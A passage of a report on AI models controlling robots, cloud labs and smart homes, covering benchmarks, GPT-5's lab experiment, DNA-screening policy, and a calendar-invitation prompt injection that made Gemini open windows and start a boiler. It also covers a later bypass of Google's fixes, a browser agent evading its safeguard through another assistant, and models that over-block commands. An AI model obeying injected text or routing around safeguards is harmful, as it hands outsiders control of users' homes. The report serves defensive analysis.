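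Grasping went much worse. The nine models together got five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms. In an extra test, Artificial Analysis told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine, including Astra, broke it at least once.

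Some of the improvement since July came from the balancing controller rather than better models, because it removed the problem that had defeated the earlier ones. Success still depends heavily on the robot's body. Robots' Last Exam, whose first results came out three days later, tests models on 16 complete workflows in simulated places such as cafés, warehouses and laboratories. Using free-floating grippers, Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and Astra one, according to *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a report on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức. When the nine models tested had to use a simulated robot with a body and two arms instead, none completed any workflow.

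The order of the models also changed between the two tests, which is a reason to give any single ranking little weight. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes the same problem in RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks on which GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, briefly came first. Astra did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number, and poorly on tasks that need precision, such as inserting tubes into a rack. If RoboDojo had included a few more precision tasks, another model might have come first.

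Long tasks remain hard because errors accumulate. Fakti.bg's *Technology giant NVIDIA and Bulgarian INSAIT have created a new platform* reports that on LADDER, a benchmark from Nvidia and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, the best general models succeeded in only about a third of the tests that needed eight to ten successive actions. A leading model built specially for robots did worse. It could move one object but almost never completed five or more actions in a row.

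Progress is nonetheless quick. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. In August 2026, the best system completed 25% of the tasks at least four times out of five, and three months later the figure was 43%. General language models now rank first and second in the paper's overall index, ahead of every system designed for robot control.

### The interface as a permission

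Berman and colleagues conclude that a model's robotics score depends as much on the body and the interface as on the model. Laurente-Ticong describes a later test that supports this, in which the group Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, and the median time was 16.6 minutes. New software let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once instead of waiting for a new model response each time. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, with a median time of 4 minutes, and the average cost of an attempt fell from about $164 to $13. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same throughout. Sending commands in batches also makes oversight harder, because the model and anyone watching have fewer chances to notice that the first command went wrong.

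Whoever picks the interface therefore also decides what the model may do to the world, even if they think of it as an engineering choice. Judged by action space alone, direct control is the broadest permission, because forces on the joints can produce every movement the body can make, including violent ones that a walking policy would never produce. Setting three speeds for a walking robot dog is a far narrower permission. But in the July experiments, the narrower permission let models do more. A model with direct control mostly made the robot fall over, while a model with the three speeds could take it across a room to where people were.

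This ordering depends on the models being bad at low-level control, and it may not last. Earlier general models mostly gave high-level instructions to another network, but GPT-6 Astra can specify the exact positions a gripper should move to, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared interfaces for Astra on a real two-armed robot. When Astra controlled the arms from what it saw, it succeeded in 90% of attempts at a hard object-selection test, compared with 30% for a conventional control system. When it could only choose from a list of preset motions, it succeeded in 25% of attempts at a simpler test. A list of safe motions can evidently be too coarse for the job, and a developer who wants the robot to work will be tempted to give the model more control.

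An owner who gives a model direct control because the model can't do much with it is relying on the model's incompetence as a safeguard. That safeguard can disappear when the vendor replaces the model, even if the permission stays the same. Berman and colleagues make the related point that a model tested alone will seem less capable than the same model connected to a competent controller. A safety test should therefore use the interface the deployed system will have.

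The interfaces also differ in what else they allow. The second phase of Project Fetch ran a coding agent on a laptop, so the agent could use the computer as well as the robot dog. Participants in the first phase unlocked the dogs' built-in backflips, so permission to use a dog's software may include movements its owner has never considered. A self-trained policy is harder to assess in advance because reading its numerical weights doesn't reveal how the robot will move. For the arm, one could let the model accept or refuse MolmoAct's proposals but not write its own. That would have prevented some bad corrections on the familiar tasks, but it would also have ruled out most of what a supervisor could add on the new ones.

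Berman and colleagues most want a limit that allows a system to affect only certain objects, but none of the four interfaces can express it. A cap on speed or force applies equally to a beach ball and a child. Enforcing a rule about objects requires something that can recognise them, preferably in a check outside the model.

### Any robot with a connection

The three experiments are directly relevant to Isola's prediction that every connected robot could become a tool for a general model in a data centre. Isola argues that improving that model could then improve many kinds of machine at once, from cars to factory arms, without new sensors, motors or onboard computers.

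The second phase of Project Fetch is good evidence that a chat model can control a robot without new robot hardware. Claude could use an unmodified Go2 after one cable was connected and a few minutes were spent on programming. Superinteressante's *ChatGPT aprende a dirigir carro* reports that three programmers at Axion Math connected GPT-6 Astra to the central computer of a Toyota Corolla, which let the model control the steering wheel and pedals. After several attempts, GPT-6 Astra drove a short course of cones in a car park. Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6 got no further than halfway. The course was much simpler than driving in traffic, but GPT-6 Astra completed it without the special training that self-driving systems get.

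There is much less evidence that one model can operate any body well. The models that scored zero out of 16 in Robots' Last Exam could do some of the same work with floating grippers. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a similar dependence in a study called CaP-X, although extra software that generated and combined several candidate programs recovered much of the lost performance. Someone still has to supply a balancing controller, a walking policy or a set of useful functions. Many commercial robots come with these, so the requirement slows adoption less than it might seem to.

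Isola expects the problems of delay and reliability to shrink, and adds that reliability matters most in safety-critical uses. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, is less optimistic, and told Understanding Robots that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and will not take over everything in robotics. Astra is also far too large to run on a robot, so a robot would probably still need its own small model in case the connection failed. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich, by contrast, thinks one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movements.

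Even on Shen's view, a large model could send commands while a small one on the robot keeps it upright, which is enough to send a robot dog into a glass door. Fitting a model to one type of robot is also slow, which gives the manufacturer time to consider what the robot should be able to do and near whom. A software update that opens the robot's controls to a general model could skip that stage. Isola expects users to give permission for such a connection, but warns in a footnote that it could also be vulnerable to hacking. An intruder would once have had to learn how the robot worked, which the team without Claude tried and failed to do in a morning, but could now leave that to the model.

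## A biology laboratory run by GPT-5

A model's slowness matters less in a laboratory, where a minute of planning adds little to an experiment that takes a day. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, a general language model released in August 2025, had spent six months designing experiments that robots then ran.

The robots belong to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a cloud laboratory as an automated laboratory that customers operate remotely through software and that sends the data back to them. At Ginkgo, each cart holds one instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator. Robot arms load the instruments, and a track carries samples from cart to cart. Ginkgo says remote customers can now use more than 70 instruments there.

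### One round of the experiment

GPT-5's task was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This technique produces proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The mixture contains DNA, cell extract, salts, sugars and many other ingredients, whose interactions are hard to predict. GPT-5 had to find the recipe that made a glowing test protein at the lowest cost per gram.

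*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how each round worked. GPT-5 first designed a set of plates, plastic trays with 384 small wells. It specified 78 mixtures for each plate, with four wells per mixture, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration. The design was a file of structured text, like the command to the oven but longer.

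A schema then checked the file's plate layout, controls, number of repeats, ingredient availability and whether each ingredient's volume was within the permitted range. Because some designs failed, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as the experiment needed. In the first three rounds, another language model, playing a senior scientist, also graded the designs that passed. Its grades did not clearly predict which recipes would do well.

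Software turned each selected design into instructions for Catalyst, the program that runs Ginkgo's carts. Dispensers put 20 microlitres of liquid in each well. An incubator kept the plate warm, usually for 20 hours, and a plate reader measured how brightly each well glowed, which showed how much protein it contained. The results went back to GPT-5, which wrote notes on them in the style of a laboratory notebook and designed the next plates.

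In the first round, GPT-5 could rely only on its training. From the fourth round, it also had a computer, web access, more detailed instrument data, and a paper by the researchers who held the previous record for low cost.

### A cheaper recipe, with a lot of help

OpenAI counts more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates over six rounds. The round-by-round account by Smith and colleagues gives lower totals, 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

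The $422 figure comes from follow-up tests that staff did by hand in small tubes. The same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre on the robots' 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. Other recipes did much better on the plates and cost only slightly more in the tubes.

It is also unclear how much of the saving GPT-5 found by itself. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the model received its new tools and the earlier researchers' paper, but staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. This makes the gains hard to attribute, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out. Before seeing that paper, GPT-5 did suggest several of the ingredients that the earlier researchers had found important. But Smith and colleagues compare the result with the previous record, not with what a conventional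 optimisation program would have found using the same number of plates.

All the authors work or have worked for the two companies, which also paid for the study. The recipes may not work for other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard laboratory test. The study is good evidence that a general model can direct a long series of real experiments, but weaker evidence that it does this better than other methods.

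Smith and colleagues report that staff wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the cell extract, bought new ingredients and monitored the laboratory remotely, but they describe the human part as mostly preparing, loading and unloading supplies. In the first round, wells with identical mixtures sometimes differed by more than 40%, which GPT-5 criticised in its notes. Staff also tested the solutions by hand, diluted some and reformulated others, and brought the typical variation down to 17%.

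### What a valid order can still get wrong

Imagine a cloud laboratory that only mixes food colouring. Its wells hold 100 microlitres, and its schema contains a list of the available dyes and the permitted amount of each. A customer's agent sends these orders:

| Invented order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 150 microlitres of water in one well | Rejected | The volume is too large |
| 10 microlitres of purple dye | Rejected | Purple is not on the list |
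| 10 microlitres of blue dye, though the customer meant 1 | Accepted | Both amounts are within range |
| The same green mixture in every well of 50 plates | Accepted | The order is wasteful but valid |
| All the yellow dye, which a school class needs tomorrow | Accepted | The schema has no information about the class |

The laboratory could limit plates per week or keep some dye in reserve, but such rules only cover problems that somebody has foreseen. It could also require customers to state a purpose. The schema would then reject an order with an empty purpose field, but it couldn't check whether a stated purpose was true.

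After running the 480 plates, Smith and colleagues found fundamental flaws in two of GPT-5's designs. In one, GPT-5 changed the fixed volume of a base solution to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule to the schema to prevent this error. In the other, GPT-5's code for converting nanolitres to microlitres divided by a million instead of a thousand, so every well on that plate received only glucose and ribose, and none made any protein.

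Two flawed plates out of 480 is a low rate, but it reflects both the model and the schema, because designs that the schema rejected never reached a plate and so weren't counted as errors. Each mistake wasted only a tray of reagents and about a day. The same division error could be much more serious in a laboratory that handles dangerous materials, and the schema would be no better at catching it there.

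### Designing, ordering and running

A laboratory can separately permit an agent to design experiments, order materials and run equipment. GPT-5 had limited permission to design experiments. It chose how much of each listed ingredient to use, but staff chose the DNA, so no valid design could have made a different protein. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' protocols because Smith and colleagues wanted the model to explore recipes instead of debugging machines. Web access in the fourth round let GPT-5 read much more but gave it no new control over the equipment.

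GPT-5 had no permission to order materials. It suggested so many new ingredients in its notes that the team asked it to rank them. Staff then bought the commercially available ones and added them to the ingredient list. Each addition enlarged the model's action space, because the schema then accepted designs it had previously rejected. Software checked the individual plates, but people decided each time whether to expand the limits. An agent that could spend money and edit the ingredient list would be able to expand those limits itself.

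Software and staff shared permission to run the equipment. The software sent accepted designs to the instruments, and the staff loaded the supplies. A person loading supplies can stop a run, but can tell very little about an experiment's purpose from trays of clear liquid.

Other laboratories give the model more freedom. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and coordinate the instruments. The system writes code for the instruments and tests it in a simulation. The test might catch an attempt to measure a sample before it is in the instrument. It would not catch a well-planned experiment with a harmful aim, which is why James Zou, in a *Nature* commentary on AutoDNA, separates operational safety from biosecurity. Zou wants laboratories to screen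 proposed experiments before running them.

AutoDNA still relied on people to prepare reagents, restock supplies and deal with some equipment failures, and its demonstrations involved no cells or animals. Turner notes that the study doesn't show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks nevertheless worries that people will set up such a system and then lose track of what it is doing. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, responded that the laboratory would need a biosecurity plan in which people explicitly authorise work and can pause a running experiment.

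### Who checks the customer

Cloud labs currently do much of their checking in conversation with customers. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists only three main providers that sell access: Ginkgo, Emerald Cloud Lab and Strateos. Emerald's contracts reportedly start above $250,000 a year. Each lab has its own software, so new customers have to work with its staff, who ask about the protocol and its purpose. The post argues that someone planning to make a pathogen would find these conversations awkward, and that companies where humans do the contracted work are a greater concern.

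That seems right for now, but part of the protection comes from the fact that the service is cumbersome to use. Ginkgo already invites researchers to submit protocols through a website. As software takes over more of the setup, staff will have fewer occasions to ask what an experiment is for. The post recommends that laboratories begin screening customers, DNA and whole protocols now, while the risk is low.

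Few rules deal with cloud laboratories directly. The United States has no single law on laboratory biosafety and biosecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*. Oversight is a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance, except under a programme for certain agents and toxins. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that export controls are also poorly suited to cloud laboratories. A foreign customer can get results from one without equipment crossing a border.

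In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed a rule that mentions "cloud lab infrastructure" and would restrict American investment in certain foreign technology. The National Law Review's article on the rule, *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, describes no duty to check a laboratory's customers.

The rules for buying synthetic DNA are much more developed. On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 framework with a national policy that also covers RNA. Under the old framework, suppliers certified their own compliance (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy has outside verification and penalties. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy from approved suppliers. Suppliers must verify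 their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) with a system that NIST has tested, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. As with the oven's remote-start setting, an agent with full control of the machine would still need a separate authorisation.

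The requirements take full effect only in October 2027, and they do not cover privately funded buyers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises expert reactions collected by *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the equipment rule applies to new machines, while many older ones remain in use. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money for its new duties.

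### When the customer is an AI agent

The supplier duties listed in NTI and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* apply whether a person or an agent fills in the order. The supplier would presumably verify the university or company whose account the agent uses. This is sensible up to a point, since an agent has no employer, address or criminal record to check, and somebody has to be responsible for the order.

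But verifying the account holder does not solve the confused deputy problem. A university may be a legitimate customer while its agent is acting on an outsider's request or on instructions hidden in a document. The supplier would see a valid account and an order that might look routine. If a cloud laboratory buys the DNA for a client, the supplier may see only the laboratory's name, not the client whose agent requested the order.

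Turner proposes keeping records of who authorised the work, in addition to screening experiments and controlling access. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a log that would follow a design from the AI tool to the DNA supplier. The log would link permission to design with permission to order, which different companies often control. They acknowledge that institutions have limited capacity to review such logs and act on them.

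Another approach is to check users before they get the design tools. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose three tiers of customer checks modelled on banks' checks against money laundering. They argue that filters on a model's output work badly in biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new design will do. If they are right, adding rules to a laboratory's schema would not solve this problem either.

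Somebody also has to review the experiment as a whole, because checks on single steps or reagents can miss how they work together. *Biosafety Cloud Lab Compliance Screener* (Gault, 2026) describes a hackathon prototype that converts protocols from several laboratory formats into a common one, connects the steps and looks for combinations that need review. It is only a proof of concept. The problem will grow if agents combine many tools. In its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, expects agents to increasingly coordinate biological software and laboratory automation across whole projects. It sees large scientific benefits in this, but also new routes to misuse.

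### Security and the cost of delay

Many biosecurity experts want to extend the American rules to every buyer. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, a bill from U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules requiring suppliers to screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Harvard's Belfer Center goes further and proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, with approval before purchase and a register of owners.

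The argument for such rules is that screening costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. That ratio must depend heavily on the estimated likelihood of a very rare disaster. The paper's claim about costs is firmer, because free screening software already exists. According to NTI, major American DNA suppliers have endorsed a law for the whole market. They have a commercial reason to do so, since firms that screen now compete with firms that don't.

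Critics and even some supporters worry about the burden on research. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who welcomes the November policy, expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act* (2026), a draft bill, addresses the opposite concern, that too few scientists can use automated laboratories because they cost so much to build. It proposes a national network of these laboratories, partly to produce data for biological AI models. More paperwork and longer waits would reduce the benefit of such a network, and small groups without compliance staff would probably suffer most.

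Supporters of screening accept part of this objection. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for 2030 for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and for access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate researchers. Uneven rules between countries make both goals harder to reach. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers, particularly in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign firms may adopt American standards anyway to keep access to the American market.

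How much a check slows research depends largely on when it happens. If people had reviewed every plate in the GPT-5 experiment, they would have checked hundreds of very similar mixtures and soon stopped reading carefully. Reviewing the customer and the project once, and again whenever the ingredient list changed, would have added very little delay to six months of work. The complaint about delay is much stronger for an agent that needs new materials every day, because it would trigger these reviews constantly.

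## A home assistant misled by a calendar invitation

A home assistant serves only its owner, but it also reads emails and invitations from strangers. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that such a message can be enough to let an outsider operate devices in the owner's home.

Researchers tested Gemini, Google's AI assistant, using their own accounts and an apartment in Tel Aviv. Each attack on the home began with a calendar invitation that contained instructions for the assistant. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation and then operated devices the user had not mentioned. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out, the shutters on four windows rolling up and the boiler coming on.

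This is indirect prompt injection, which also threatens agents that read the open web. In a direct attack, the attacker types to the model, but here the instructions arrived in a calendar invitation and the user was the victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) defines the attack as text influencing an agent when the text's source has no authority to direct it. Gemini was therefore a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that injected instructions can steer an agent without appearing to break any access rule.

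Google had already divided Gemini into parts to prevent this. An orchestrator, the model that plans the work, calls separate agents for the calendar, email and home devices. Each agent's working material is private, and only the orchestrator can start another agent. But the calendar agent's results included the outsider's text, and they went to the orchestrator, which could also control the home devices.

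### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

Nassi and colleagues analysed 14 scenarios, only three of which involve home devices.

| Class | What the injected text does | Scenarios and risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Changes what the assistant tells the user in one conversation | Abusive content (high), spam (medium), phishing (very high) |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Plants something in the assistant's saved memory | Disinformation (low) |
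| Tool misuse | Misuses the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding calendar events (medium) |
| Automatic agent invocation | Gets a different agent to act | Opening windows (critical), starting the boiler (high), switching lights (high) |
| Automatic app invocation | Opens other apps on an Android phone | Downloading a file (medium), locating the user (high), streaming video of the user (critical), stealing meeting details (very high), stealing emails (critical), a self-spreading worm (critical) |

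The paper documents some of the listed attacks better than others. It relies on another researcher's earlier work for disinformation, and it describes phishing and the worm as extensions of other attacks, not as separate trials. The home attacks are among the better documented. The paper shows that the attacks could work but not how reliably, because it reports no success rates for any of them.

The difference between tool misuse and automatic agent invocation matters most for physical machines. Tool misuse confined to the calendar agent can damage only the calendar. With automatic agent invocation, the invitation's text can get a second agent to act, so the possible harm depends on everything the assistant is connected to.

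### How the study rated the risk

The researchers adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They scored the financial, operational, safety and privacy impact of each scenario from negligible to critical, and took the highest of the four scores as the overall impact. Opening the windows was severe for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy, because somebody could photograph the resident, so its overall impact was critical. Starting the boiler and switching the lights were rated moderate.

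Likelihood was the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. The researchers scored the attacks first as they found them and then as they expected them to be with a set of recommended defences in place. For the windows, the scores were:

| Factor | As found | With the recommended defences |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop) | 1 (a cluster of AI chips) |
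| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (doctoral-level skill in AI) |
| Opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the defences work in detail) |
| Preparation | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User's part | 2 (a common request) | 2 |
| Average | 2.5, "very likely" | 1.17, "unlikely" |

Nassi and colleagues then used a matrix to combine each threat's impact and likelihood into one rating. They report that 73% of the threats rated high, very high or critical. Their list has ten out of 14, or 71%, a negligible difference.

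The word "likely" is more misleading. These scores measure how easy an attack is but not how many people would want to open a particular stranger's windows, so even a very easy attack can be rare.

With the recommended defences, the estimated risks fell to medium for six scenarios, including the windows, low for four, including the boiler and lights, and very low for the other four. The researchers based these ratings on what an attacker would need to defeat the defences, not on attacks against a Gemini that had them, and left the impact scores unchanged. One more point on any factor would put the windows back at high, because the average would rise to 1.33, or "moderately likely", and "unlikely" ends at 1.2.

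### Google's fixes and a way around them

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), published on 13 June, thanks them by name and describes five layers of defence. Trained classifiers scan emails and files for malicious instructions, and added text instructs the model to keep to the user's task. Other software removes suspicious links, the assistant asks for confirmation before certain risky actions, and a notice tells the user when a defence has blocked something. Google gives deleting a calendar event as an example of a risky action, but states in the researchers' paper that confirmation also covers device control.

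Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations, and found the defences robust. Yair, one of the three researchers, then looked for a way past them. According to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a report from SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, the old method of controlling devices now failed every time, but a new one, sent through ordinary phone messages, could again control windows, boiler and lights. It could also do things the first study had not managed, such as adding false information to Gemini's long-term memory and scheduling recurring actions.

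Yair reported this on 17 August 2025, the same month that the first study became public, and Google confirmed a fix on 14 November. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anybody had used the technique outside the research. But Yair got past the new check by trial and error, whereas the first study's estimate involved months of preparation and a cluster of chips. Google may not have installed the exact combination that the estimate assumed, so this does not refute the estimate, but it does suggest that such estimates deserve little trust until somebody has attacked the finished product.

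Google attributes the November fix to improvements in its classifier. A classifier is a trained model and will sometimes be wrong, so improving it makes attacks harder, but a message could still cause the assistant to open the window. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), a post from Google's security team, accepts that the problem can't be solved permanently. It describes a central system of fixed rules on confirmation, links and sequences of tool calls, which staff can update faster than they can retrain a model. It also reports that training has lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but gives no figures.

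Filtering can also make the assistant less useful to legitimate users. According to Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, Gemini may leave suspicious material out of an answer or not answer at all. One malicious email could therefore stop a user from getting a summary of the rest of the inbox.

There is less public evidence about rival home assistants. BGR's *Can Your Amazon Alexa Devices Be Hacked?* reports no widely known, unpatched way to take over current Alexa devices remotely, and says that most documented attacks require physical access or tricking the user. This is reassuring about the speakers, but it doesn't test how the assistant handles a stranger's text. Meanwhile, Amazon is giving the assistant more to read and do. *Alexa+ just got a major free update* (Wilmot, 2026) describes wider control of home devices, more connections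 to outside services and new payment options.

AI browsers have the same structure, since they read web pages while logged in to the user's accounts. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the security company Zenity found more than 20 security issues in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one experiment, OpenAI's safeguards stopped its browser agent from completing a purchase on Amazon, but the agent could ask Amazon's shopping assistant, which completed it. A home has the same weakness if an assistant without permission to open the door can ask another assistant that has permission.

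### Asking the user first

Asking the user to confirm an action is the obvious defence, and it would have stopped the original attacks if the user had read the question and said no. Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that some actions should not be fully automated. But people soon stop reading confirmation requests, which is also the problem with reviewing every plate in the GPT-5 experiment.

If a household gave its assistant 30 commands a day, confirming each one would mean about 11,000 questions a year, and the answer would almost always be yes. The user would probably approve a false request out of habit. Asking only about windows, locks and the boiler, and only after the assistant has read something from an outside source, might cut this to 100 questions a year. People can pay attention to that many, but somebody has to decide correctly in advance which actions are risky.

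Leaving that decision to the model may not work. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models watching video of home scenes could tell real commands from television speech, text on screens and overheard conversation. One model asked the user in 82 to 100% of the 17 scored cases, depending on how much information it had. In repeat runs with different random settings, 16 of its 17 decisions changed at least once, so its questions reflected instability more than caution. Other set-ups blocked nearly everything, and none raised the alarm by itself when a person really fell. Only three of the cases called for action and the models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do much better. But a model that always blocked would have scored 82% on accuracy while being useless, so a safety score that leaves out refused commands can be misleading.

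Nassi and colleagues propose a way to ask the user less often. The system works out what it would do with and without the outside material, and asks only if the two results differ. This would catch an invitation that makes the system open a window. The check roughly doubles the computation, and it would also flag every legitimate request that depends on outside material, such as "turn the heating on when my sister's train gets in".

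The second attack on Gemini exposed a different weakness. The check established that the user had said yes, but not that they knew what they were agreeing to. It would be safer for an ordinary program to read the command and ask the user to confirm the named device and action, ideally on a screen with a button. On-screen confirmation would be harder for people who use a voice assistant because they can't look at a screen, for example while driving.

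A countdown with a cancel button is quicker, but it relies on the user to stop the attack. An undo button helps only after the action has happened. Neither helps when nobody is looking at the phone. Nassi and colleagues recommend both, but left them out of their estimate.

### Taking permissions away after reading

A stricter rule is to block the assistant from starting the home agent once it has read text from outside. This needs no judgement from the user, and Nassi and colleagues recommend a version of it. A program outside the model can enforce the rule, so persuasive text cannot override it.

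The program needs labels showing which tools bring in outside text and which act on the world. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) sets out labels that could do this. It marks a timed switch as a physical, high-risk tool and a meeting lookup tool as one that reads "unfiltered" data. A rule could then block the switch after the meeting lookup.

The rule blocks many useful requests that require the assistant to read outside text and then control the home. "Check when my first meeting is and warm up the bathroom before it" needs the calendar and then the heating, which is the order the rule forbids. The restriction also has to last as long as the outside text stays in the conversation. If it ended after one reply, an attacker could write instructions that take effect after that, and if the text got into long-term memory, it could affect later conversations.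 A user who reads email through the assistant every morning might find the home controls switched off for most of the day, and would probably look for a way to disable the rule.

### Separating the reader from the actor

The restriction has such large drawbacks because the same model reads strangers' text and controls the tools. SafeBreach argues that the design is at fault, since a single model receives the system's instructions together with everyone else's text. The alternative is to use two models, so that the one reading a stranger's text has no tools and the one with the tools never sees that text.

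Gemini's separate agents were a step in this direction, but the calendar agent could pass on free text. A stronger version would let that agent return only fixed kinds of answer. To warm the bathroom before a meeting, the acting model needs a time, such as 8:30, but not the meeting's title or description. An ordinary program can check that the calendar agent's answer is a time and discard anything else. The user's screen can still show the title, as long as the title never enters the acting model's input.

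An outsider could still send an invitation for a false 5:00 meeting and make the heating come on early. But the invitation could no longer open a window, because it would supply only a time of day. Separation limits the attacker to the choices the developer allowed, so the possible harm depends on the worst of those choices.

This separation makes the assistant less flexible, because a developer has to decide in advance what each kind of answer may contain. That is easy for times and hard for requests such as "do what the plumber's email says about the boiler", where the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in the outside text. No fixed set of answers covers such requests, so the assistant would have to refuse or show the user the proposed steps. A general assistant is attractive largely because it can do this kind of task, and companies will be reluctant to give up that ability.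 The separation must also cover every input, including what a camera picks up, since written signs can mislead robots as well.

### Keeping some devices out of reach

The simplest way to limit such attacks is to connect fewer devices. If Gemini has no access to the windows, an invitation cannot make it open them, however skilled the attacker is. This again applies the principle of least privilege, and it requires no advance in AI.

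This restriction also removes abilities that people may want. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), researchers wrote their own tools, with a temporary token that could be revoked at once, because Home Assistant's interface for exposed devices was too limited and excluded all administrative tasks. If security researchers find the interface too restrictive, ordinary owners will often feel the same. People who cannot easily get up to open a window also lose more from the restriction.

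Owners can at least decide which devices to connect based on the harm each could cause, for example connecting the lamps but not the door lock. Nassi and colleagues advise users to switch off agents they do not need, but argue that the company has to provide the main defences, because most users are not security experts and may not understand what they have permitted.

The number of possible routes from an outsider to a device depends on how many sources the assistant reads as well as how many devices it controls. An assistant that reads three sources (invitations, emails and shared documents) and controls three kinds of device (windows, a boiler and lights) has nine such routes. Letting it read phone messages too adds three more, even though it controls the same devices.

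### A staged attack with no known victims

The researchers attacked their own accounts and devices, and nobody has identified a real victim. Google told WIRED that malicious hackers had not exploited the flaws and that real prompt-injection attacks were "exceedingly rare". In a statement included in the paper, Google calls the scenarios theoretical. Google also contends that the researchers had changed the default settings for who can add invitations to a calendar.

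The objection about settings has some merit. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks arrived through emails or document titles, but the three home attacks in the paper used invitations. Their stronger reply is that strict settings do little against an acquaintance whom the calendar already recognises, such as a former friend. The later attack through phone messages weakens the objection further, because it reached the same devices without using the calendar.

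Calling the attacks "theoretical" seems too dismissive, because they moved real shutters through a product on sale to the public. The demonstration is strong evidence that such attacks were possible and that the first set of fixes left another way to carry them out, but it is very weak evidence of how often anyone will use them. A burglar has older ways to get into an apartment and would still need to go to the right address. The absence of known victims is some evidence that the danger was small in 2025, though a person whose boiler came on unexpectedly might well blame the app and never report an attack.

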